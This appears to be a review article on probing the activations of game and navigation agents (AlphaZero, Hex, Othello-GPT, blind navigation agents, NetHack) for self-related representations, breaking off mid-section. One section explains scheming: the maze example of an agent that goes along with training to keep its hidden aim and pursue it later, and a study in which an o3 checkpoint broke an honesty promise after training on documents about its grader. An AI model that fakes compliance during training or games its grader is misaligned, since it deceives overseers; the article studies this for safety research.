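# What game-playing and navigation agents represent about themselves: the interpretability evidence

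## The agents, and what it would mean for one to represent itself

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, often a game, and receives a number called reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the program so that it collects more reward in future. Most such programs today are neural networks, and some beat the best human players at chess, Go and other games. Nobody writes their strategies by hand, so researchers have to look inside the networks to learn what they compute. This research is called interpretability. Much of it concerns what a network encodes about the game, but some also bears on what the network encodes about itself as a player: where it is, which pieces it controls, whether it is winning and what it is about to do.

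### Policy, value and hidden state

An *agent* is a trained network that chooses actions in a game or simulated world. At each time step it takes in an observation, such as a chess position or a patch of map, and picks an action. It usually has two outputs. The *policy*, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives a probability for each action $a$ in situation $s$. The *value* estimates how much reward is still to come:

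$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \mid s_t = s\,\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Immertreu, Schilling and colleagues (2025) used this standard set-up in *Probing for consciousness in machines* to train agents on small maps from the dungeon game NetHack. The agents received a reward of 1 for reaching a staircase and lost 0.001 for every step.

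AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, has the same pair of outputs. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, write its network as $(p, v) = f_\theta(z^0)$, where $z^0$ is the position turned into numbers, $\theta$ the network's weights, $p$ a probability for each move and $v$ the expected result of the game. A separate search procedure uses these outputs to look ahead. The network has 20 layers between input and outputs, and each produces 16,384 numbers, called *activations*. Because the activations change with every position while the weights stay fixed after training, the activations are where to look for what the network encodes about its current situation.

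AlphaZero's network receives the whole board as input. An agent that observes only part of its world needs memory, and many agents store it in a *hidden state*, a set of activations that the network carries from one time step to the next. Immertreu and colleagues gave their later agents a window of 5×5 or 3×3 squares and a hidden state of 512 numbers. Anything such an agent encodes about the rest of the map has to come from its earlier observations and actions.

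Many game agents learn by *self-play*, playing against current or past versions of themselves. AlphaZero trained for a million steps, switching to a newer network to generate games every 1,000 steps. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) trained a single network to play a fighting game as either player, swapping the players' entries in the input as needed so that the network's own fighter always appeared in the same slot.

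AlphaZero's network receives only the board as input, never the result of the game. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, uses that result. Some other designs also give the network the last reward as an input, but that number is about the game and doesn't indicate that the network's weights are about to change.

### Probes

The most common tool for reading activations is the *probe*, a small model that researchers train to predict some chosen quantity from the agent's activations. They freeze the agent, run it through many situations and record the activations $z$ in each, together with the true value of the quantity, say the agent's column on the map. Then they fit a vector of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

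$$\text{prediction} = w \cdot z + b$$

comes as close as possible to the truth. For yes-or-no quantities they pass the sum through the function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which squeezes it into a range from 0 to 1. The score that counts is the one on held-out data, meaning situations that played no part in the fitting. McGrath and colleagues fitted probes for graded chess concepts on 100,000 positions and scored them on a further 30,000. With 16,384 activations to draw on, a probe can easily fit noise, so they also penalised large weights. Their score was

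$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (\text{truth} - \text{prediction})^2}{\sum (\text{truth} - \text{average})^2}$$

which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better than always guessing the average.

When a probe of this form succeeds, the quantity is *linearly decodable* from the activations, meaning that a reader could extract it. This does not show that the agent uses the information. McGrath and colleagues state explicitly that their probes measure correlation, not causation.

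### Six things an agent might represent about itself

A *self-related representation* is an internal encoding of some fact about the agent, whether or not the agent treats the fact as being about itself. Six such facts come up in research on game-playing and navigation agents, or in arguments about that research.

| What the agent might represent | A test for it |
|---|---|
| Where it is | A probe recovers the agent's location when the current observation does not give it away. |
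| Which side, body or units are its own | When control passes from one candidate to another, the encoding of "own" moves with it. |
| How well it is doing | Activations predict the final result or the reward still to come. |
| What it will do next | Activations predict moves several steps ahead, and changing those activations changes the moves. |
| That another player acts as it does | When the agent's own policy changes, its forecast of that player changes to match. |
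| That training is changing it | When a cue shows whether this episode will update the weights, the agent's choices depend on the cue. |

Some tests are harder to pass than others. An agent with a value output passes the test for representing its own prospects almost automatically, because training fits that output to the results. The test for representing another player who acts as the agent does requires much more than predicting the opponent well, because an agent could learn to predict a copy of itself the same way it would learn to predict a stranger.

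A chess position shows how far the easier items can go without the harder ones. White has a king on g1, a queen on e2 and a rook on e1. Black has a rook on d8 and a king on g8, shut in by pawns on f7, g7 and h7. White, to move, can force mate. The queen goes to e8 with check, Black's rook takes it, and White's rook takes back with mate. AlphaZero, playing White, doesn't have to infer which pieces are its own or where they are, because its input lists the pieces of the side to move in one set of channels and the opponent's in another, and turns the board round when Black is to move. Its value output should be close to a certain win. Giving up the queen for a rook makes sense only if the recapture is taken into account, so a network that favoured the sacrifice without help from the search would presumably be encoding something about its own second move, the recapture.

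Now suppose this is a self-play game, so that the same network will choose Black's reply. It doesn't matter who plays Black, because taking the queen is Black's only legal move and White can foresee it from the rules alone. It also doesn't matter whether the game will go into the training data, because the same position with the same recent moves gives the same input, and therefore the same activations. AlphaZero's training procedure does add randomness to self-play, so an odd move or two in the recent history could be a faint clue that the game is a training game. But the network learns only from training games, so it can't learn to distinguish them from other games.

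*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) uses the example of a 3×3 maze in which the agent starts at the bottom left and training rewards it for reaching corner A, at the top left. An ordinary agent in this maze could encode which square it is in, which marker moves when it acts, and its plan to move up twice. If reaching A earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the value of the agent's state is 0.9 at the start and 1 after the first step. There is no other player to represent, and the agent can solve the maze every time without any information about its own weights.

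In the paper's version, the agent's real aim is to reach corner B, at the top right, in as many of its five runs as possible. If it goes to B in either of the first two runs, training changes its aim to A. An agent that heads straight for B gets there once and spends the other four runs going to A. An agent that has information about this schedule goes to A twice, keeps its aim, and then reaches B three times. The example assumes that the second agent has *training awareness*, meaning that it represents itself as a system whose behaviour a training process is changing. The two agents can have identical maps, bodies and aims and still differ in training awareness.

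### Encoding a fact and recognising it as one's own

Even the simpler items in the table involve a distinction that philosophers have worked on for decades, between believing something about a person who is in fact you and believing it about yourself. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), Perry recalls following a trail of sugar round a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack, and finally realising that he was that shopper. He had a true belief about the person making the mess from the start, but he stopped to see to the sack only when he realised that he was that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) likens what was missing to the "you are here" arrow on a map. It also retells David Lewis's story of two gods who know every fact about their world, including what each god does, but neither knows which of the two he is. Some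 philosophers object to treating such beliefs as a separate category, but the change in Perry's behaviour needs explaining either way.

Hauser (2026), in *Thinking of Oneself as Someone*, describes the distinction in a way that lets one look for it in an animal, and potentially in a machine. A desert ant finds its way home by path integration, adding up its own movements to keep track of its position. It needs only a distance and a bearing to the nest. If someone picks the ant up and moves it, it walks to where the nest would have been. Its representation concerns the ant without containing anything that stands for the ant. Fruit bats seem to do more. When experimenters released some of them inside a crater about 80 km from their cave, the bats flew about at random until they cleared the cliffs, then headed home, apparently by placing themselves on a mental map. For Hauser, genuine self-representation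 requires an element that stands for the system, as distinct from other objects or from states it might have been in, and a disposition to steer by that element and update it from the senses. A bat that doesn't recognise its own reflection has the element but lacks the disposition.

Many game agents need no internal element that stands for themselves, because their input is already arranged from their point of view. A window centred on the agent shows everything relative to the agent, and AlphaZero's board is always shown from the perspective of the side to move. A probe that recovers "the agent's position" from a hidden state therefore doesn't show that the network represents that position as its own. Researchers supplied the label, and the network may hold only a quantity that helps it steer.

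De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues, in *Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023), use a definition that closes this gap. In their minimal computational sense, a self is a representation of one's body in a specific time and place, *including* the recognition of that representation as the agent. An earlier version of the work describes a "tag" on the representation. They built simple video games in which the player must first work out which of several candidates it is, and found that people do this nearly optimally while well-known reinforcement learning algorithms fall far short. Working out which thing in the environment one controls is *self-identification*, and it can be quite explicit. In a transcript in *Reason to Play* (2026), the language model DeepSeek V3.2 plays a Zelda-like game whose prompt does not identify the player's character. The model writes that it might be the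 green object or the dark blue one, and chooses "up". The dark blue object moves from (6,9) to (6,8), and the model concludes that it controls that object.

Immertreu and colleagues use "self model" much more loosely. They trained probes that predicted the NetHack agent's coordinates better than chance, and in the abstract they present this as evidence of rudimentary world and self models. Yet they define a self model as something that processes the agent's perceptions of its internal state, and a coordinate on a map is not obviously an internal state. They acknowledge in their discussion that future work still has to separate self models from world models. Under the definition in De Freitas and colleagues, decodable coordinates show that the agent represents where its body is, but leave open whether it recognizes that body as itself.

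An agent may also be given a fact about itself and not use it. The Smash Bros. paper reports anecdotally that its networks failed to adapt their strategy to the character they were playing and instead relied on the few moves that suit every character.

### Why scheming presupposes training awareness

Training awareness matters because a model needs it for *scheming*, which means behaving well during training to protect its own aims and gain power later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, defines schemers as models that understand the process used to train them, and puts the chance of scheming at about 25 per cent if developers use baseline methods to train a goal-directed, somewhat better than human model that is aware of its situation. In the maze, an agent that aims at B and doesn't know about the updates walks to B, and training changes it. Carlsmith makes the general point that, before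 a model has such awareness, training penalises schemer-like goals whenever they reduce reward. Showing that an agent lacks training awareness would therefore rule out scheming by that agent, whatever its aims. Training awareness alone is not enough for scheming, because *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* lists two further conditions: the agent's aim must extend across updates, and it must expect the threat of modification to end.

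High reward alone is not evidence of such awareness, because a model can reliably earn reward without internally representing the concept of reward, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. To test whether language models represent what scores them, they tried to give copies of a model different beliefs about the grader (the automated process that scores a model's outputs). They trained the copies on invented documents that described the grader as rewarding either task completion or honesty. A late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 broke an explicit promise of honesty 87 per cent of the time after training on the task-completion documents, and 9 per cent after training on the honesty documents. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. A chess network can't read documents, so evidence about what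 it represents has to come from its activations and its play.

A chess network's narrow input does not by itself rule out training awareness. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* describes an agent that picks up the facts while running, such as a stock-forecasting system whose data include news about AI. A chessboard provides no such information. But the paper also says that training itself could build the information in piece by piece, if each piece raised the score, and that an agent of modest ability might learn the effects of updates as it learns any other regularity, with no concept of a training algorithm. Training would build this knowledge into AlphaZero only if knowing about the updates improved its moves or its predictions of who wins, and it is hard to see how it could.

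## Probes of board-game networks: AlphaZero, Hex, Go and Othello

Chess is convenient for probing because programmers have already turned much of what players know into formulas. Before chess engines used neural networks, they evaluated a position by adding up hand-written scores for features such as material, king safety and mobility. McGrath and colleagues took 93 of these scores from Stockfish 8, a leading engine of that kind, and added 116 mostly simpler concepts of their own, such as whether a side has a pinned knight or how many isolated pawns it has. They tested which of the 209 a linear probe could recover from AlphaZero's activations.

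McGrath and colleagues trained a separate probe for every concept at each of the 20 layers, and repeated this for many copies of the network saved at different points in training. This gives each concept a grid of scores by layer and training time. They call a plot of this grid a what-when-where plot, because it shows what the network learned, when, and at which layer.

The positions came from human games, although AlphaZero was not trained on any. Because the same positions were used throughout, a probe can score better on a later copy of the network only if the network's activations have changed. The penalty on the probe's weights pushes most of them to zero, so a successful probe uses only a small fraction of a layer's 16,384 activations. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers used equal numbers of positive and negative examples and rescaled the score so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect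 probe scores 1.

Three controls help in interpreting the probe scores. A probe on the raw input shows how much of a concept can be read from the board without the network. A probe on the untrained network is useful because even random layers spread the input over many more numbers, which can make a concept easier to decode. The third control replaces the concept with random numbers. In the journal version of the study, McGrath and colleagues report that probes for these random numbers scored zero everywhere.

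### What the chess probes recovered

Stockfish's overall score for a position is hard to predict because it combines all the other Stockfish scores. Probes did very badly on it early in AlphaZero's training. They began to improve substantially after 16,000 training steps, and from 64,000 steps they reached an $r^2$ above 0.75 after ten layers. Probe scores for many other concepts started to rise at around 32,000 steps, roughly when AlphaZero also began to favour standard opening moves. In the trained network, probe scores typically rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off. A second training run, from different random starting weights, produced similar plots.

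Some concepts became harder to decode in the later layers. Probe accuracy for Stockfish's threats, material and imbalance scores (imbalance compares the two sides' mix of pieces) peaked early and then dropped sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network may use this information in an intermediate step and then discard it, or may keep it in a form that a linear probe can't read. The plain difference in material, counting a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, became easier to decode with depth, so the drop for Stockfish's material score doesn't mean that AlphaZero loses information about which side has more material. Stockfish's score also includes adjustments for the particular position.

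Other concepts never became decodable. The probe for the number of a side's pawns on the same colour of square as its bishop scored low even at its best layer, and probes for a few concepts stayed near zero throughout. Pawn concepts are over-represented among these failures, and the probing method may be the cause. There are more pawns on the board than any other piece, so a probe for a pawn concept may need to read many activations at once, which the penalty discourages. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks a concept.

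### Which of the concepts concern the agent

Many of the concepts McGrath and colleagues probed for concern the player whose turn it is, although they did not set out to study self-representation. The concepts can be sorted by how they relate to that player.

| What the concept concerns | Examples |
|---|---|
| Danger to the agent | Its king is in check. The opponent could checkmate it in one move. |
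| What the agent can do | It can capture the opponent's queen. It can give check. |
| How well the agent is doing | Stockfish's overall score. The difference in material. |
| What the agent has | The number of its pieces. Whether it has both bishops. |
| What happens next | A capture takes place on a given square on the next move. |
| Neither player in particular | Rooks or queens of both colours occupy the same open file. |

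The row on what happens next is less relevant than it looks, because the labels for those concepts record what the human player did in the game the position came from. A successful probe would therefore be predicting a human's move, which might differ from AlphaZero's own choice.

As the earlier chess example showed, AlphaZero's input already separates its own pieces from the opponent's and turns the board to face the side to move, so the other rows, whose concepts are labelled "mine" and "opponent", are less promising than they look. The input is a stack of 119 8×8 grids. Twelve describe the current position, one for each type of piece on each side, and most of the rest do the same for the seven previous positions. A few cover details such as castling rights and move counts, and one gives the colour of the side to move.

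A probe that finds "my bishop pair" in layer 5 can show that the network keeps or combines information about certain bishops, but not how it tells its own bishops from the opponent's, because the engineers already separated the two in the input. As expected, the number of pieces each side has can be read from the raw input at every stage of training.

Go networks also represent stones as "own" and "opponent's" instead of black and white. One example is the network in Leela Zero, an open-source Go program that follows the design of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. Some of its channels carry each player's stones through the whole network. This is unsurprising, because the input already separates the stones this way. It has eight 19×19 grids for the current player's stones, one for each of the last eight positions, and eight more for the opponent's. Two further grids give the colour of the player to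 move, which the network needs because White gets 7.5 extra points for moving second.

The chess concepts are also limited because all 209 are functions of the position and the game it came from, so the correct label would be the same whoever was playing. Facts about AlphaZero in particular would include its opening preferences, which differ between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez, where White's third move brings a bishop to b5, two runs ended up giving 93 and 89 per cent of the probability to the reply Nf6, while two others gave 89 and 86 per cent to a6. Each network's policy output shows this preference once the position is on the board. Nobody probed for it a move earlier, when the network is playing White and could use the preference to predict how a copy of itself would reply.

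### The opponent's mate threat

The mate-threat concept is true when the opponent could checkmate the playing side in a single move if it were the opponent's turn. Probes recovered this hypothetical with high accuracy, and the accuracy kept rising through the whole network.

Training pushes the policy of AlphaZero's network towards the search's move probabilities, so it rewards a network that can anticipate some of what the search will find, even though the network could in principle leave looking ahead to the search. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network has learned to look at least one move ahead. They are slightly more cautious in the journal version, where they say only that some one-step planning is "arguably encoded".

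That seems a fair reading, but the label looks only one move ahead. If it were Black's turn in the earlier position where White mates by giving up the queen on e8, White would be threatening to force mate in two moves, but the mate-threat label would be false because Black's rook could take the queen after the first. The label also depends only on the rules, so it is true whenever a mating move exists, whether the opponent is a beginner who would miss it or another copy of AlphaZero. Decoding it shows that the network computes what the opposing pieces could do to its king, which is a fact about the agent's situation, but not that the network predicts what a particular opponent will do.

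Two other analyses support the idea that the network computes possible moves for both sides. In one, the researchers broke each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns without using any chess labels. Some patterns traced possible diagonal moves for the side to move, and others traced the opponent's. In the first layer these moves reached at most three squares, which makes sense because each layer combines information only from neighbouring squares. A pattern in the third layer appeared to count how many opposing pieces could reach each square. Most patterns in later layers remain unexplained.

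The other analysis looked at the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In twelve of the worst cases the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, and in all twelve White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can probably ignore a half-finished exchange because Stockfish searches deeper until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through one, so its network has to account for the coming capture. If so, the probe's errors reflected a difference between the two programs' evaluations, which arose because AlphaZero's network had information about what was about to happen.

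### From chess concepts to the agent's own prospects

To find out what goes into AlphaZero's value output, McGrath and colleagues turned the method round and predicted the output from the concepts:

$$\hat{v} = \tanh(w \cdot c + b)$$

$c$ is a list of concept values for a position, the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are fitted, and tanh maps the result to a value between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). The formula was refitted for successive copies of the network, so the weights show how each concept's connection with the value changed during training.

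With only the differences in piece numbers as input, the fitted weights took about 128,000 steps to approach the piece values that beginners learn. McGrath and colleagues also ran the analysis with six of Stockfish's broader scores. In the journal version, they report that material and space (roughly, how much safe room a side has) had a detectable weight by 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility took more than 8,000 steps to reach a detectable weight, and their weights grew substantially only from about 32,000, just as probes began to find these concepts in the activations. Imbalance ended up with almost no weight, which fits the probe results, since imbalance is decodable in early layers but not in the last one before the outputs.

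The value output is the clearest self-related representation in AlphaZero. It guides the search and, in 80 per cent of self-play games, it could also make the program resign, which happened if it put the program's expected score at 5 per cent or less. The link between the value and the human concepts is less clear. The formula shows that positions with an exposed king tend to get a lower value, but the network might be responding to something else that tends to accompany an exposed king.

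McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can't distinguish a concept from another quantity that reliably accompanies it, and that testing on new positions doesn't help if the two occur together there as well. The usual remedy is to change one thing and see what follows, but chess concepts are hard to change separately. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. The researchers could have edited the activations directly, but they worried that this might push the network into states that never occur in play, where its later computations would make no sense. They also say that no particular score is enough to conclude that a network definitely represents a concept.

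Probes are also limited to what somebody thought to label. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players might not have. They searched for directions in the activations that separate AlphaZero's preferred line of play from worse lines it considered. They kept those that helped a weaker copy of the network learn, then discarded those that human games could explain equally well. After studying examples, four grandmasters together solved 24 of 51 puzzles, up from 13 of 52 before. The sample is tiny, and the training may simply have primed them to look for strange moves. The method also selects for concepts that improve play, so it would probably miss anything the network encoded about itself that didn't affect its moves.

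### Hex: comparing probes with behaviour

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) used probes and behavioural tests on the same concepts to check whether an agent uses what it encodes. The agent was an AlphaZero-style program for Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling hexagonal cells, one trying to build a chain from top to bottom and the other from left to right. The researchers used a 9×9 board and examined 21 saved copies of the agent from different stages of training.

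They chose nine patterns that Hex players learn. The simplest is the *bridge*, in which two empty cells connect two pieces that are not adjacent. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the owner fills the other, so the connection is safe. Other patterns are more elaborate versions of this, or concern links to the edge of the board. There are also negative patterns, such as *dead cells*, which can't affect the result no matter who fills them.

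For the probes, a program generated 2,500 boards per concept, with and without the pattern. The boards without it had the same number of pieces, but the pattern's pieces were scattered. As a control, the researchers used one fixed scrambling to move every cell's contents to another cell, then trained a second probe on the network's activations for the scrambled boards. These boards contain the same information as the originals but make no sense as Hex positions. Subtracting the second probe's accuracy from the first's gives a score for how much the network's knowledge of Hex contributes.

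The behavioural tests used 100 boards per concept. In a test of the bridge, the opponent plays into one of the two connecting cells, and the agent loses unless it answers in the other. By the end of training, the agent could use all the positive patterns to win, but it still made pointless moves in a quarter of the dead-cell tests. Probes also scored lower on the negative patterns. Lovering and colleagues suggest that a wasted move has no effect if the result is already settled, so training does little to discourage it.

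More surprisingly, the agent's behaviour began to improve before the probe results did. The explanation seems to be that the agent combines a network with a search, which can find the right response to an attack on a bridge by trying out moves, even if the network doesn't represent bridges. Training then teaches the network to imitate the search, and the concept appears in the activations later. So good play by an agent that uses search is poor evidence about what its network represents, including facts about the agent itself.

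Probes decoded the same pattern best in the final layers when using it would win the game at once, and in the middle layers when it was only useful in the long run. Lovering and colleagues offer two guesses about why, but didn't test them. A pattern that wins at once may feed directly into the choice of move, or recognising that it wins may require information from the whole board, which takes more layers to assemble.

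The Hex network learned for itself which cells are neighbours. It receives the board as a flat list of cells, with nothing to indicate which ones touch. By about three quarters of the way through training, the first-layer weights for neighbouring cells had become similar enough to reconstruct the board's layout almost perfectly. The network did not have to learn to tell the players apart in this way, because its first layer has a separate set of weights for the current player's pieces.

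The study doesn't establish a causal link between what the probes detect and how the agent plays. Showing that the agent mishandles a bridge on the same boards where its network fails to encode one, for example, would have helped to establish it. In every behavioural test, the opponent is also about to complete a winning chain, so an agent might pass just by blocking the chain. Lovering and colleagues point out that the agent's results varied a little from pattern to pattern, which suggests that the pattern matters too.

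### Othello-GPT: a learned code for "mine" and "yours"

In chess, Go and Hex, the engineers supplied the split between own and opposing pieces. The example of a network that *learned* the split is a language model, not a reinforcement learning agent. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained this small model on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs. Each new disc must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour.

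The model, Othello-GPT, takes only a list of moves as input, with one symbol for each of the 60 squares where players can put a disc. It gets no picture of the board or statement of the rules. The main version was trained to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. It receives no reward and isn't trained to win. Even so, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, against 93 per cent for an untrained copy. Memorization can't explain this, because a version trained without games that began with one of the four possible opening moves did almost as well on games that began with that move.

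Li and colleagues then probed for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates above 20 per cent at every layer of the trained network, not much better than the 27 to 29 per cent on an untrained one. Nonlinear probes, which were small two-layer neural networks, had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent on the trained network but about 26 per cent on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the model had built a representation of the board, but not one with a simple linear form.

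The earlier linear probes had used the wrong labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network for "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means the colour of the current player at each step. A linear probe for these labels reached 99.6 per cent accuracy at its best layer, whereas linear probes for black and white never got above 75 per cent.

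A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. Then the colour of the disc, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is

$$c = m \times t$$

No weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ equals their product, so if the network encodes the two separately, a linear probe cannot recover colour, while a nonlinear probe can multiply them. This account also fits the 75 per cent figure. Averaged over a game, about half the squares are empty, so a probe that perfectly identified the empty squares and guessed the colour of each disc at random would get roughly three quarters of the squares right.

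One of the baselines in this study looks too weak. Nanda and colleagues report about 35 per cent accuracy for a linear probe on an untrained network, but always answering "empty" would score higher. Their other baseline, which always chooses the most common colour for each square at each point in the game, is a fairer comparison. It scores 61.8 per cent, still far below the 99.6 per cent for the probe on the trained network.

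### Editing the Othello board

Both teams then edited the representation to test whether the model's predictions would change to match. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until their nonlinear probe decoded a different board, for example one with a disc switched from white to black. Nanda and colleagues used a simpler method. To change a square from "yours" to "mine", they added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activations at each layer.

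Each edit was scored by comparing the legal moves on the altered board with the same number of the model's top predictions. The score counted the legal moves missing from those predictions and the illegal moves among them, and was averaged over 1,000 test cases.

| Edit | No intervention | Li and colleagues' method | Adding one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching a disc's colour | 2.72 errors | 0.12 | 0.10 |
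| Removing a disc | 2.73 errors | 0.11 | 0.02 |

After an edit, the model predicts moves that would be legal on the edited board rather than the actual one. According to Nanda and colleagues, the edits by Li and colleagues worked even for boards that no legal sequence of moves could produce. This is much stronger evidence than the AlphaZero probes provide, because it shows that the model uses its encoding of "mine" and "yours" to make its predictions.

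The model's attention heads, the components that carry information forward from earlier moves, are consistent with this. Some attend only to "my" moves and others only to "your" moves, so each of these heads switches between odd-numbered and even-numbered moves at every step.

From about the middle of the game onwards, however, the model often arrives at the right legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes decodable. It may be able to take shortcuts because few empty squares are left and most of them are legal moves. Edits to the board representation still worked well late in the game, averaging 0.11 errors, so the model probably uses both the board and the shortcuts.

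*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) questions the earlier methods and re-tests the hypothesis on other language models, which learned to predict single moves well when trained on enough games. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe for the relative labels succeeds even on a single-layer Othello-GPT. It also describes the model as alternating between acting as White and as Black, depending on the length of the sequence so far.

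The word "mine" calls for caution because Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both sides in every game, so a disc that counts as "mine" at one step counts as "yours" at the next. The model encodes whether a disc belongs to the side whose turn it is. This is convenient because the rules are the same for both colours. With relative labels, a single procedure can find the legal moves on every turn, whereas with black and white labels the model would need two procedures, or one that took the colour into account. This encoding doesn't require the model to have a side of its own, and in games of random moves no player is trying to win.

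AlphaZero's engineers chose the same arrangement by hand, and in self-play the same network also takes each side in turn. In both cases "own" switches colour with every move. Tracking whose turn it is would be enough to produce this switch, so it may not meet the test of following control from one candidate to another, though it appears to. A better test would be to train a network that always plays Black, receives the board in plain black and white, and also has to predict White's replies. If its code for "mine" stayed with the black discs while it predicted White's moves, the code would mark the side the network plays; if it switched to the white discs, it would mark only the side to move.

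## Probes for the agent's own position

Unlike a chess player, an agent in a maze or a house has a location in its environment, and researchers can easily record its coordinates and train a probe to predict them. The probe's success means little if the simulator gives the agent its coordinates or if the agent appears in the images it receives. Probes are informative when the agent has to work out its location from memory.

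### Blind agents with a position sensor

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents with no camera or sense of touch to navigate virtual houses copied from real buildings. The agent is a cylinder 0.2 metres wide that can move forward 0.25 metres, turn by 10 degrees or stop. In each episode, it starts at a random place and receives the coordinates of a target, for instance 5 metres north and 2 metres west of the start. It has 2,000 steps to reach the target and stop within 0.2 metres of it.

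In houses not used in training, the agents reached the target 95.1 per cent of the time, with a path efficiency of 62.9 per cent. Path efficiency is the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken, averaged over all episodes, with failures counted as zero. An agent with a depth camera, trained on a larger set of buildings, reached the target 94.0 per cent of the time with an efficiency of 83.0 per cent. For comparison, the researchers wrote a simple program that heads straight for the target and follows any wall it hits. Even when it was always given the better direction to turn, its efficiency was only 46 per cent.

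The agents are blind, but at every step they receive their exact position and heading relative to the start, along with the target and their own previous action. Because the simulator does the path integration, a probe that recovered the agent's current position would only be reading back an input, and Wijmans and colleagues don't offer one as evidence. The agent does have to build its own record of the obstacles.

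The agent can detect a wall only by trying to move forward and ending up somewhere unexpected. A linear probe on its memory, which consists of 3,072 numbers, detected with 98 per cent accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision. Ten of those numbers were enough for 96 per cent. Plotting steps by these ten values gave four clusters: one for collisions, one for free forward moves and two for turns. The reported baseline is 50 per cent, for random guessing, which is too low if most steps are free of collisions, because always answering "no collision" would then beat it. Still, a collision is a fact about the agent's own body that no single input contains, so the network has to compare an action with its effect.

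The researchers rebuilt the agents' memory from only the most recent observations to find out how far back it reaches. The agents almost never reached the goal with one observation, and their performance kept improving up to about 1,000 steps, in which an agent covers 89 metres on average. This figure is rough because these agents had not trained with a shortened memory. Other agents did, but even those with the longest memory that was feasible to train, 256 steps, performed worse than the unrestricted agents.

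When an agent had reached its target, they then copied its final memory into a second agent of the same design and sent that agent over the same route. They had trained the second agent to start from such memories. Its efficiency was 85.0 per cent, compared with 62.9 per cent for the first agent. The difference overstates the effect of the memory, partly because the second agent never had to attempt routes on which the first had failed. A fairer comparison is with second agents that started from an empty memory, or from the memory of an untrained network that the researchers had moved along the same path. Second agents that started from the trained agent's memory scored 13 points higher on efficiency and 4 points higher on success than either group.

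The transplanted memory worked equally well for the journey back. The second agents left out detours and sometimes cut through places where the first had never been, but they stayed close to its path. On the less efficient routes, they were on average 0.32 metres from it on the way out and 0.55 metres on the way back, or one to two forward steps. Since another agent could use the memory, it largely contains information about the house.

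The researchers also used a separate network, the decoder, to predict floor plans from the memory, showing which parts of the floor were free within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. The overlap between predicted and true plans (the area they share divided by their combined area) averaged 32.5 per cent, against 12.5 per cent with an untrained agent's memory. Some of this overlap comes from what the decoder learned about houses in general. For instance, if an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder tended to add a parallel one, as in a corridor.

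The memory contains some information about the agent's own history. Decoders estimated where the agent had been 100 steps earlier, relative to its current position, with an average error of 1.0 metre. Decoders given a memory from another episode were off by 3.2 metres, so the first result doesn't come only from knowing how these agents usually move. Errors were larger for positions on detours, which suggests that the agent keeps mainly what helps it reach the target. Decoders also predicted the agent's position 10 steps ahead better than decoders given another episode's memory. Further ahead, they made large errors whenever the agent was going to turn back, as one would expect, because an agent that could foresee a dead end would avoid it.

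In one variation, the network did have to keep track of its own position. The researchers switched off the second agent's position sensor, leaving it with only the transplanted memory and its previous action, and added a reward for turning the right way. It often managed routes of up to 5 metres but did poorly on longer ones. This task requires path integration, although a running estimate of the distance and direction to the target would be enough, as it is for the desert ant on its way home. Wijmans and colleagues measured only how well these agents navigated, so their results don't show whether the agents contain grid-like units, artificial neurons active at places that form a regular, roughly hexagonal pattern.

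### Coordinates in NetHack

Immertreu and colleagues probed for the agent's current position. Their NetHack agents search a room of 15×15 squares for a staircase, starting from a random square. Some rooms contain three monsters, some contain 15 invisible traps that teleport the agent to a random free square, and the hardest kind is dark and contains both. The researchers trained a separate agent for each kind of room, recorded 230,000 steps per agent, and trained probes on 200,000 of them to predict the agent's column and row.

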